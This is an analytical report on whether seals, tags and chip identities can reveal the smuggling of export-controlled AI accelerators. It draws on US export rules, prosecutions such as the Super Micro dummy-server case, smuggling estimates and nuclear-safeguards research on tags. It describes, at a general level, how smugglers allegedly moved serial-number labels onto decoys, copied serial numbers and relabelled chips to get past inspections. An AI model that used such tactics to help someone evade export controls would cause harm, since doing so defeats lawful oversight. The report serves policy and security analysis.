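# Can tamper evidence on AI accelerators survive a motivated smuggler?

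## What seals, tags and chip identities are supposed to prove

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. Here, the term also includes the package and board that the chip sits on. The United States controls where the most capable accelerators may go and who may have them, but some are still diverted, meaning moved to a place or user that the export rules forbid. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways of giving each accelerator a mark, a seal or an electronic identity, so that an official could later find out whether somebody had moved, swapped or opened it. The idea predates AI accelerators. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have sealed nuclear material for decades, and US national laboratories have a long record of trying to defeat seals.

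### What the export rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls and has widened them in steps since October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to certain countries, including China, and the government can choose to allow sales. It has allowed sales of H200s to China, which Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect to ease Chinese firms' shortage of computing power in the short term.

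BIS's newest rule, the interim *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, but exempts companies with a US headquarters or parent. It also requires a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing speed. An H200 rates at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the rules still do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms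 inside the United States.

These conditions still apply after the sale. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the new rule, the data-centre control also covers later re-exports, transfers within a country and changes of use, whether or not the present holder took part in the original deal. So a chip can leave the factory lawfully and be in breach a year later, even if nobody lied at the first sale. BIS therefore has to know something about the chip's whereabouts long after the exporter's paperwork is complete.

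At present, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly does not know where exported AI chips are. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two reasons in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that US companies design and sell abroad, which puts the chips out of easy reach of US law enforcement. A chip also often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. BIS tries to trace chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary confessions and occasional checks overseas. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after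 the initial export.

### What an identity can attach to

The regulations cover both the chips and the computers that contain them, and a mark can go in several places, from the chip itself to the packaged shipment.

| Layer | What it is | What happens to it in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Die | The piece of silicon that does the computing | Stays in its package for life |
| Package | The housing that joins the die to its memory and its electrical contacts | Normally stays on one board |
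| Board | The circuit board that carries the package, with power parts and connectors | Technicians can move it to another server |
| Server | A case or tray holding several accelerators, often eight, with ordinary processors and network cards | Owners repair, upgrade and resell it |
| Rack | The cabinet that holds the servers and supplies power and cooling | Stays put while servers go in and out |
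| Shipping box | The crate or carton for transport | The customer opens it and throws it away |

A manufacturer might store a secret number in the die, print a serial number on the board, stick a label across the seam of the server case or run a cable seal through the hasp of a crate. Each identifies the thing it is attached to and whatever nobody can separate from it. A label on a server case identifies the case, but it is evidence about the eight accelerators inside only as long as there is good reason to think they are still the same eight.

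The hardware layers do get separated, often for legitimate reasons. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design that would let the owners of accelerators prove how they use them. In *Part II* of the proposal, they mention that Amazon fits its own network cards into Nvidia's large rack systems. They would surround the hardware with a protective enclosure, but they leave open whether it should enclose a single chip, a board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack. The choice affects security and also maintenance, because a technician would have to break the enclosure to replace a failed part inside it.

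### Tags, seals and locks

Most of the useful vocabulary comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The team's job was to find ways round security devices. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by team members Johnston and Garcia, defines a tag as a device or feature that identifies an object or container, such as a car's licence plate. It may be added to the object or already part of it. A tag meant for security should be hard to counterfeit and hard to "lift", which means moving it from one object to another without damaging the tag or being noticed.

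A seal provides evidence of entry but, unlike a lock, isn't meant to prevent it. Even a strip of foil that a child could tear may be a good seal, provided that nobody can mend or replace it afterwards. A burglar alarm reports entry at once, whereas a seal reveals it only when somebody inspects the seal.

A seal needs a tag-like feature of its own because someone could otherwise replace it. If a box is closed with plain tape, anyone with a second roll can cut the tape, empty the box and close it again with a fresh strip. The inspector then finds an intact seal, but not the one applied at the factory. A serial number is the simplest remedy, but it works only if the number is hard to reproduce and somebody recorded which number went on which box. Johnston and Garcia add that a security tag also needs a seal-like feature, because a tag that doesn't reveal tampering with itself can end up on the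 wrong object. For example, if a paper sticker with a serial number peels off cleanly, someone can move it to another box.

An electronic identity is a tag in this sense. A chip stores a secret number, its device key, which it uses to sign messages. Through attestation (a signed answer to a remote party), the chip can prove which chip it is and what firmware it runs. Counterfeiting the tag means copying the key. It still matters what the tag is attached to, because a key held in one component of a server identifies only that component.

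### A defeat depends on the inspection

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, a 1996 paper by Johnston and Garcia, gives the definition that matters most for judging any scheme. It defines defeating a seal as reaching what the seal protects without leaving evidence that "can be detected by the inspection protocol used for that seal". Whether a seal is secure therefore depends on how it will be examined. The same attack on the same kind of seal can succeed at a warehouse where the guard glances at the number, and fail at a laboratory where an analyst takes the seal apart under a microscope.

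The Los Alamos team built this into a four-step scale. An attack at the bottom step fools an inspector who follows the usual or recommended procedure. At the second step it survives an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal, at the third a careful look at the inside as well, and at the top state-of-the-art forensic analysis. Of 289 defeats it had demonstrated on 198 seal designs, the team placed about 15 per cent at the top, while noting that nobody can prove that no technology would ever catch them. A good enough examination should in principle have found traces of most of the others. That helps only if somebody pays for one, and with thousands of servers in a hall, the realistic figure to ask for is how many attacks fool an inspector who follows the usual procedure.

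Detection is also probabilistic. Inspectors sometimes miss a crude attack or catch a subtle one, and if they become more suspicious to miss fewer attacks, they will accuse more honest owners. Johnston and Garcia observe that for most uses a false accusation is about as unwelcome as a missed attack, except where the goods are cheap enough to discard on suspicion or a reliable forensic examination can settle the doubt. Accelerators are too expensive to discard, so a scheme for them needs a second, more thorough test for seals that look odd. Without one, inspectors will learn to accept those seals.

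An evaluator therefore has to examine both the seal itself and what Los Alamos researchers call the use protocol. The protocol covers how staff buy, store, fit and inspect seals, keep records and dispose of old seals, and how well they are trained. The researchers consider a tag or seal no better than its use protocol.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A scheme for marking accelerators may set out to establish any of the following:

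1. This is the same object that somebody recorded earlier.
2. Nobody has opened it since.
3. It is where its owner says it is.
4. It works, and is not a replica.

An accelerator's identity, integrity, location and working condition each require different evidence. A tag provides evidence that it is the same device recorded earlier, while a seal provides evidence of whether it has been opened. An inspector can check its location in person, or a trusted server can time a signal to the chip and back. Someone has to run the hardware to find out whether it works.

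Suppose a worker fixes a genuine numbered label across the seam of an empty server case. A year later, an inspector finds that the number matches the record and that the label is unbroken, with no trace of interference. The inspector correctly concludes that this is the same case and that nobody has opened it by that seam. But the accelerators that the paperwork assigns to the case could be in any country. Nobody had to defeat the label, because nobody checked what was inside the case when it was attached. US prosecutors allege a similar substitution, with dummy servers standing in for real ones, in a legal case involving the server maker Super Micro.

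A successful test also does not establish which chip was tested. An inspector can watch a real H200 run a test program at the right address and still not know whether it is the one the exporter shipped there or one borrowed for the inspection. To identify the chip, the inspector needs a tag tied to the part that does the computing, and a registry of who each chip belongs to and where it should be.

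All four claims concern the hardware, but the export rules also concern people. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who has acquired it and checks on what they use it for. Until last month, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips abroad that it could not lawfully import, because BIS had held since an advisory opinion of January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the November rule, a data centre can violate the controls because of who is logged in, which no seal will detect, even if every accelerator is genuine, sealed and in the right place.

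### Leaving evidence and reacting to an attack

The devices described so far are tamper-evident, meaning they leave a lasting sign of interference for a later inspector to find. A tamper-responsive device reacts during the interference, for example by erasing its secret key or permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe a hybrid, an enclosure whose wall contains a physically unclonable function, which is a structure with random physical variations that are meant to be impossible to copy. The chip derives its key from measurements of the wall, so damage to the wall corrupts the key and the chip can no longer sign messages to prove its identity.

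Reacting to tampering is stronger protection than leaving evidence of it, but it costs more. It usually needs always-on sensors and a battery to run them, and a false alarm can destroy a working accelerator that nobody has touched. Tamper evidence is simpler to build, and Petrie and Aarne think it could be enough where somebody can inspect the accelerators and misuse does not have to be stopped immediately. They also argue that evidence deters a covert opponent, who wants to keep looking compliant, but that only a reaction works against an overt opponent, who does not care about being caught.

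While a smuggler's front company still hopes to buy more chips, it has good reason to keep its seals looking intact. Once the hardware is in a country US inspectors cannot enter, the new owner can tear off every label. Petrie and Aarne concede that some older seals could apparently be defeated, but argue that tampering with a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide. That seems right for the setting they have in mind, a data centre that stays open to visits, but it is less reassuring when the accelerators leave the data centre altogether.

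Whatever its materials or cryptography, all tamper evidence depends on someone later reading it and being able to act on what they find. IAEA inspectors return to the places where they left their seals, but BIS has no comparable routine for chips. Avellar describes an agency with a small budget and outdated technology. She writes that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not close the gap, and that no system yet exists for accrediting private auditors instead. She adds that verification only detects violations, so an investigation and then a penalty must follow.

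Inspectors usually have to check for a diverted accelerator at the site it left, where the registry lists a sealed server and the buyer has to produce one, because they can't read the seal, tag or chip identity where the accelerator is now.

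## How AI chips are diverted and what a smuggler must fake

The most detailed public account of a faked inspection of accelerators comes from a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. The Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the indictment, whose claims were all allegations at the time and mostly still are.

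### The Super Micro case

Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the manufacturer and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Many of the servers went from US assembly lines to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that the manufacturer's staff would approve the orders.

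Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They give no total for the whole scheme, but *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, quotes a passage of the indictment in which prosecutors say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. The study also supplies the main estimate of the scale of smuggling.

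The real servers had gone, so prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the manufacturer's servers, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer's compliance team in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were allegedly reused for a US Commerce Department inspection, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) places in December 2025. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them in the manufacturer's packaging. The only tool prosecutors mention in this work is a household appliance. Sun is also accused of lying to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

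Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work, and the Justice Department has published the pictures. Prosecutors do not claim that anybody noticed a disturbed label, and their release does not say whether the auditors in August or the officer in December believed what they saw. The case suggests that people with a great deal of money at stake expected the stickers to fool an inspector, but it does not prove that they did. BIS already had some suspicions, as it had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI.

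Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

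### Cases without a staged inspection

Most of the other public cases involve less elaborate staging. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, divides the smuggling route into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment, and lists 11 possible tactics along it. A smuggler can get through all four stages with paperwork. The dummies at Company-1 came later, when somebody asked to see the goods.

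On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian reseller called EarthMade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes charges that include false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and that it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. In one transaction Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer based in China. The published account mentions no decoys, only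 documents naming a permissible customer.

Front companies can also order a lot of hardware at once. In another case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to buy servers meant for China. In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, for about $170 million.

False customs declarations can hide the goods as well as the customer. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at the country's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, in a shipment declared as electric components. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials link the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized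 72 servers. They have not named the chips' final destination.

In the US investigation Operation Gatekeeper, the alleged deception included relabeling the chips themselves. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a December 2025 release, covers several connected prosecutions. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. In a separate complaint, prosecutors allege that associates of Fanyue Gong obtained Nvidia chips through straw buyers and sent them to US warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fictitious company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts.

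Gong's workers allegedly disguised real accelerators as something worthless, whereas Sun is accused of making worthless boxes look like real accelerators. A label that left an obvious scar when removed might have alerted a customs officer who opened one of Gong's crates and knew what an Nvidia label should look like. It would have been less useful at Company-1's warehouse, because any scarred server could already have been in China.

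Thieves steal some accelerators before they reach the buyer. They have taken more than $100 million worth of computing and related equipment from US transport since June 2026, including $38 million in a single theft in Reno, according to an NBC investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. Their methods include hacking accounts, ramming vehicles and faking GPS signals. ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026) adds a case from November. Thieves can also take the wrong load, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*. Theft differs from the other cases because the owner will report it. A seal on the trailer adds little when the whole trailer is missing, but a list of the stolen serial numbers may help the police if the chips turn up.

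### How many chips reach China

Only estimates exist of how many chips have been smuggled. Tavenner gives an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, which fits Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000. Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways, from the chips that leave legal trade and from the chips on sale in China.

For the first, its researchers listed the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips. They lowered that total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second correction matters more, because if only a tenth of smuggling has been detected, the true total is ten times the known one. They assume that between 10 and 80 per cent has been detected, with 25 per cent as the middle value, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

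For the second route, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Much of this follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with a claimed stock equivalent to around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

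Epoch AI also compared its results with those of CNAS, which covered 2024, and of the newsletter ChinaTalk, which extended the CNAS work to 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as more than one. The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
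| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between the columns is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. Epoch AI's final range is also narrower than the range from either of its two methods, partly because it averages them, as its researchers point out. Two companies account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on its list of alleged diversions. Super Micro accounts for about 80,000, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, accounts for the rest. According to press reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent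 to about 86,000. The difference might have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of the missing 50,000 having gone to China.

Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than 200,000 chips in two years. Its central estimate would make smuggled hardware about a third of China's total AI computing power. For judging a tamper-evidence scheme, the exact figure matters less than the size of the shipments. Smuggling on this scale moves chips by the pallet, so a scheme that only catches travellers with a few chips in a suitcase would miss most of it.

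### What the smuggler has to work with

Seal designers often assume an intruder who must open a container quickly and leave before the owner returns. A smuggler with a front company owns the hardware, or at least holds it lawfully, so nobody will report a break-in. Staff can open the cases for plausible reasons, such as repairs, without making guards or neighbours suspicious.

The front company also has privacy and time. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 had rented the warehouse, and about three months passed between the large shipments of April and May 2025 and the August audit, then another four before the Commerce inspection. Smugglers may also be warned of inspections. Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who had been notified copied the serial numbers of servers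 already in China and attached the copies to other equipment.

Johnston and Garcia warn that tags can be counterfeited or lifted. The smugglers in Allen's testimony counterfeited them, and Sun, in the Super Micro indictment, allegedly lifted them, or at least moved stickers from one surface to another. A serial-number sticker resists neither attack, and neither requires a laboratory.

The cost of faking a seal is also unlikely to deter a smuggler. The 27 servers in the EarthMade case cost about $280,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would leave a margin of $140,000 to $280,000 per server before bribes, freight and middlemen. Spending $1,000 per server on faking a seal would use up less than one per cent of that margin. A seal that is tedious or moderately expensive to fake will therefore not deter a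 smuggler for long. If the allegation is right, the thousands of replicas at Company-1 are a fair indication of how much trouble people will go to.

Smugglers may also have help from insiders at the seller. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro and a manager in its Taiwan office of helping to get the orders past the company's compliance team. Insiders in such posts could learn what auditors check and when they will visit. If the seller also fits the seals and keeps the only record of which seal went on which server, an insider might tamper with the seals or the record too. Nobody has alleged this of Super Micro, but it would be unwise to design a scheme that assumes everyone at the seller is honest.

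The smuggler needs to deliver working chips, but the buyer has little use for an unbroken American seal. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so dealers can advertise openly and customers can judge the chips by whether they run. In the Gatekeeper case, prosecutors allege that a Hong Kong logistics company had people inspect the relabelled chips on its behalf. Those inspectors can hardly have been checking the Nvidia labels, which were gone. A seal on the real hardware matters to such a buyer only if removing it damages the chip or stops it working.

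So a smuggler only needs a substitute that passes for the server when someone comes to inspect it. The smuggler doesn't have to open the real server and close it again without a trace, which is what most seal testing is about.

The authorities do better with evidence that smugglers don't know about, because they can't fake what they haven't noticed. US officials have hidden location trackers in selected chip shipments under investigation, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. This works only in small numbers. If every server held a hidden device, the people who take servers apart would soon know about it, and it would then have to withstand tampering like any other tag.

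### Three aims

Smugglers differ in how long they need to be believed, and that largely decides whether tamper evidence can touch them.

Some smugglers want to look compliant indefinitely. A front company that hopes to keep ordering must be able to account for everything it has already bought, a total that grows with each order. Company-1 seems to have been in this position for much of 2024 and 2025. Tamper evidence is most useful here because the company needs the same chips to be working in China and present in its warehouse. If the tag is part of the chip, or comes off only with visible damage, it leaves with the chip. The company then has to copy the tag or explain its absence, which is much harder than moving a sticker.

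Repeated inspections are more likely to expose decoys than a single visit. If each visit had a 30 per cent chance of exposing them, four independent visits would do so with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Real visits are less independent, because an inspector who repeats the same procedure on the same decoys will probably reach the same conclusion. Prosecutors allege that Company-1's warehouse used some of the same dummies twice. Changing the procedure between visits would recover some of the lost benefit, as would methods that expose a decoy directly, such as switching the server on.

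Other smugglers only need to get through one inspection. They may be waiting for a last large delivery, or for time to move money and people. Lasting evidence is much less useful against them because no inspector will return to check it. The inspector has to recognise the problem on the day, or take away evidence, such as the seal itself or a good set of photographs, that others can examine while it still matters. If a laboratory finds a forged seal six weeks later, that may give prosecutors a useful exhibit and BIS a reason to refuse the next order, but it will not bring back the chips. Even an alert auditor at Company-1 in August 2025 would have been about three months too late to stop the servers that left in April and May.

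A third group of smugglers cuts off contact or never has any. Some buy through a front company, ship the goods and stop answering inquiries, while others steal a trailer of chips without ever dealing with the seller. Tamper evidence can do almost nothing about either, because no one presents the chips for inspection and so the smuggler has nothing to fake. A durable identity may still help if customs officers intercept the chips or investigators buy some on the grey market, because it could lead back to the first buyer even after somebody has changed the labels. That depends on a tag and a registry, though, and the condition of the seal adds little. The proposed Chip Security Act would require remote checks of a chip's location, which would partly address this kind of smuggling, since BIS would at least know to ask for an explanation when a chip stopped responding.

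A smuggler can also change aims. A front company that has appeared legitimate for a year may decide to vanish as soon as it hears that BIS has stopped a shipment, and seals that deterred it until then will no longer do so.

It is hard to say how much smuggling falls under each aim. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for over four-fifths of the chips on Epoch AI's list, and in both cases someone went to the site to look at the equipment. If the allegations are right, much of the known volume passed through companies that wanted to stay in business, which is encouraging for tamper evidence. However, the public record is biased toward companies that stay in one place long enough for investigators to find them. A front that closes after a single shipment may never appear in an indictment, so the smugglers whom seals cannot affect are probably under-represented.

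### Why a state under safeguards is a different opponent

A state under nuclear safeguards is in some ways a harder opponent than a chip smuggler. It owns the buildings, employs everyone in them, has years between decisions and can assign a national laboratory to defeat a seal. No chip smuggler in the public record has comparable resources. If skill at defeating seals were all that mattered, IAEA methods that are adequate against a state would be more than adequate against Company-1.

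Nuclear safeguards and AI chip controls differ in what happens after an inspector finds a broken seal. Neither a reactor nor the government responsible for it can move to another country. The IAEA can ask for an explanation, measure the material again and, if the answers are poor, take the matter to its governing board. The state cannot escape the consequences, and it may have an innocent explanation that it is keen to prove. A broken seal therefore starts an inquiry, and it is useful evidence even if it is not conclusive.

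A front company may have no one left to question. Its directors can close it and open another under a new name, in a country where BIS needs the host government's permission to visit. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and has still not come to court. Nobody can measure the missing chips again either. Seals on accelerators can work as they do in safeguards only if someone who will still be around has to answer for missing hardware, and the most likely candidate is the seller. A large server maker could lose its reputation, assets and future export licences. If it had to account for every server whose seal could not be found, it would have good reason to check its customers carefully, provided that someone outside the firm also held the records.

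## Choosing which part of the hardware to mark

A passive tag needs no power supply and lets an inspector identify an object by a visible or measurable feature, such as a printed number, an engraving or a random scatter of reflective flakes. The designer of a marking scheme has to choose where to put the tag as well as which kind to use. For accelerators, the location matters at least as much as the kind, because even a perfect tag proves only that the part it is attached to is still there.

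### From the shipping box to the die

The layer that carries a passive tag also determines who can read it.

| Tag on | What it identifies | What someone can replace without disturbing it | Who can read it without dismantling the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping box | One consignment | Everything inside | Anyone handling the freight, until the customer unpacks it |
| Server case | The case | Any board inside | Anyone standing beside the rack, if the tag is on an exposed face |
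| Board | The board | The package soldered to it | Usually nobody, because the case hides it |
| Package | The package and the die in it | Almost nothing in ordinary repair work | Nobody, because the cooling hardware covers most of it |
| Die | The silicon that does the computing | Nothing | Nobody with a camera |

In a typical server with eight H200s, each accelerator is a module that technicians can unplug from a larger board. A tag on that board is therefore little better than one on the case. A tag has to be on the module to provide evidence about a particular accelerator.

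Even then, the tag may not stay with the die. Only solder holds the package to the module, and a repair workshop with the right equipment can move a package from one board to another. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says that buyers have always wanted proof that a chip "wasn't stolen out of a system, re-manufactured, and given to me". He gives no figures, and his remark does not show that anyone does this with accelerators. Markings on the outside can also be altered, as they allegedly were in the Gatekeeper case. An inspector who finds the right tag on a board has identified the board, but still needs other evidence that it carries the right die.

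### Marks made to a design

A printed serial number is the cheapest tag. Anyone with a phone can read it, which makes it good for taking inventory, but the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly moved labels of this kind onto dummies.

Manufacturers can make labels harder to peel or harder to copy. In *Tagging RDT&E*, Hill, Dressel and colleagues (1994) report on several years of work for the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body that was developing tags for arms-control inspections. They describe multilayer commercial tapes that tend to tear or split when removed. They also assessed a system for examining printed labels under a microscope, which shows small printing flaws that distinguish two labels with the same number. The inspector compared the magnified picture with an earlier one by eye, but some of the differences were so subtle that Hill and colleagues recommended an objective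 method instead. Examining a label under a microscope should expose a reprint, but not a genuine label that someone had moved intact, since the flaws move with the label.

A mark engraved or etched into the surface can't be peeled off, but it can still be copied. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, by Tolk, sets out four principles from Don Bauder, who started this line of work at Sandia National Laboratories, another US nuclear weapons laboratory. The first is that anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design. Tolk's example is the counterfeit credit-card holograms then coming out of Hong Kong. Bauder also believed that people could copy any surface feature, at every magnification practical for field use, and any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated. He thought a randomly produced pattern in more than two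 dimensions would be the hardest to copy. Etching is still useful, and the IAEA's new seal carries etched patterns, but an engraved serial number on an accelerator would be a more durable label that a smuggler could still copy.

How hard a tag must be to copy depends on what a copy is worth. Tolk writes that an adversary might spend several million dollars per tag to copy those on some weapons systems. The profit on one smuggled server would not cover that, so accelerators may not need the strongest tag available. They may need a stronger one if a smuggler could spread the cost of forging equipment over thousands of servers.

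### Reflective particle tags

Sandia applied Bauder's principles in the reflective particle tag, which it developed to identify missiles under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). A technician mixes flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore, into clear liquid plastic, paints the mixture onto the object and hardens it with an ultraviolet lamp. The flakes settle at random positions and angles. Different flakes flash when light comes from different directions, so a forger would have to place thousands of tiny reflectors at the correct angles as well as in the correct spots.

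To enrol the tag, the technician photographs it under lights from several directions (20 in the version Hill and colleagues tested) and stores the pictures as the reference. An inspector later has to place the reader within about a millimetre of its original position, because the pattern changes with the viewpoint. Marks on the tag help with alignment.

The computer then keeps only the brightest one per cent of each picture, lines up the old and new versions and treats each as a list of brightness values. If those values are a₁, a₂ and so on in the old picture and b₁, b₂ and so on in the new one, their similarity is

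100 × Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

The score is 100 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no bright spot in common. For example, a simplified picture of a tag might have just three points, with brightnesses 200, 0 and 100. A second picture of the same tag might have brightnesses 190, 10 and 105, which would score 99.8. A different tag with brightnesses 0, 210 and 20 would score about 4. Real scores for genuine tags are lower because of dirt, glare and imperfect alignment. The computer calculates one score for each lighting direction and takes the median.

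Somebody then has to set the minimum score for a match. If this threshold is too high, inspectors will reject genuine tags, and if it is too low, they may accept the wrong tag. Hill and colleagues calculated that with a threshold of 20.6, one genuine tag in a million would fail, while a different tag would pass about 3 times in 10²². Doubling the threshold to 41.2 reduced false matches to about 5 in 10⁴⁹, but one genuine tag in a thousand would then fail. False matches are already so rare at the lower threshold that inspectors would never notice the improvement, but over 100,000 readings the higher threshold would lead to about 100 false accusations instead of probably none.

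These error rates are too small to observe in an experiment, so they come from a statistical model. They describe accidental resemblance between two tags. A deliberate copy might score far above 20.6, which is a reason to set the threshold higher than chance alone would require. Tolk reports that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag, but he worked for the laboratory that invented it. He also warns that experienced people can reliably match the photographs by eye and still miss the small shifts in a careful counterfeit.

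In later tests at Sandia with better software, Gonzales, Wang and colleagues made about 1.2 million comparisons between pictures of 244 tags (*Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, 2009). Their program looked for distinctive features in each picture and measured what share of them it could line up. Pictures of the same tag averaged 45 per cent, and pictures of different tags never scored above 0.46 per cent. The lowest score for the same tag was 3.28 per cent, because some pictures were out of focus, but any threshold between 0.46 and 3.28 per cent would have sorted every pair correctly. However, the program could not detect whether somebody had altered a small area of a genuine tag, which matters if the tag also serves as a seal.

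*Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in which software also had more trouble reading a tag's printed label than recognising its pattern. In 1,543 attempts on three tags, the automated reader identified the tag correctly whenever it worked, but 14 per cent of attempts failed, mostly because the software could not read the label, which it needs to find the tag's reference pictures. A barcode might solve the problem. If it did not, a hall with 10,000 tags would need about 1,400 repeat readings per visit.

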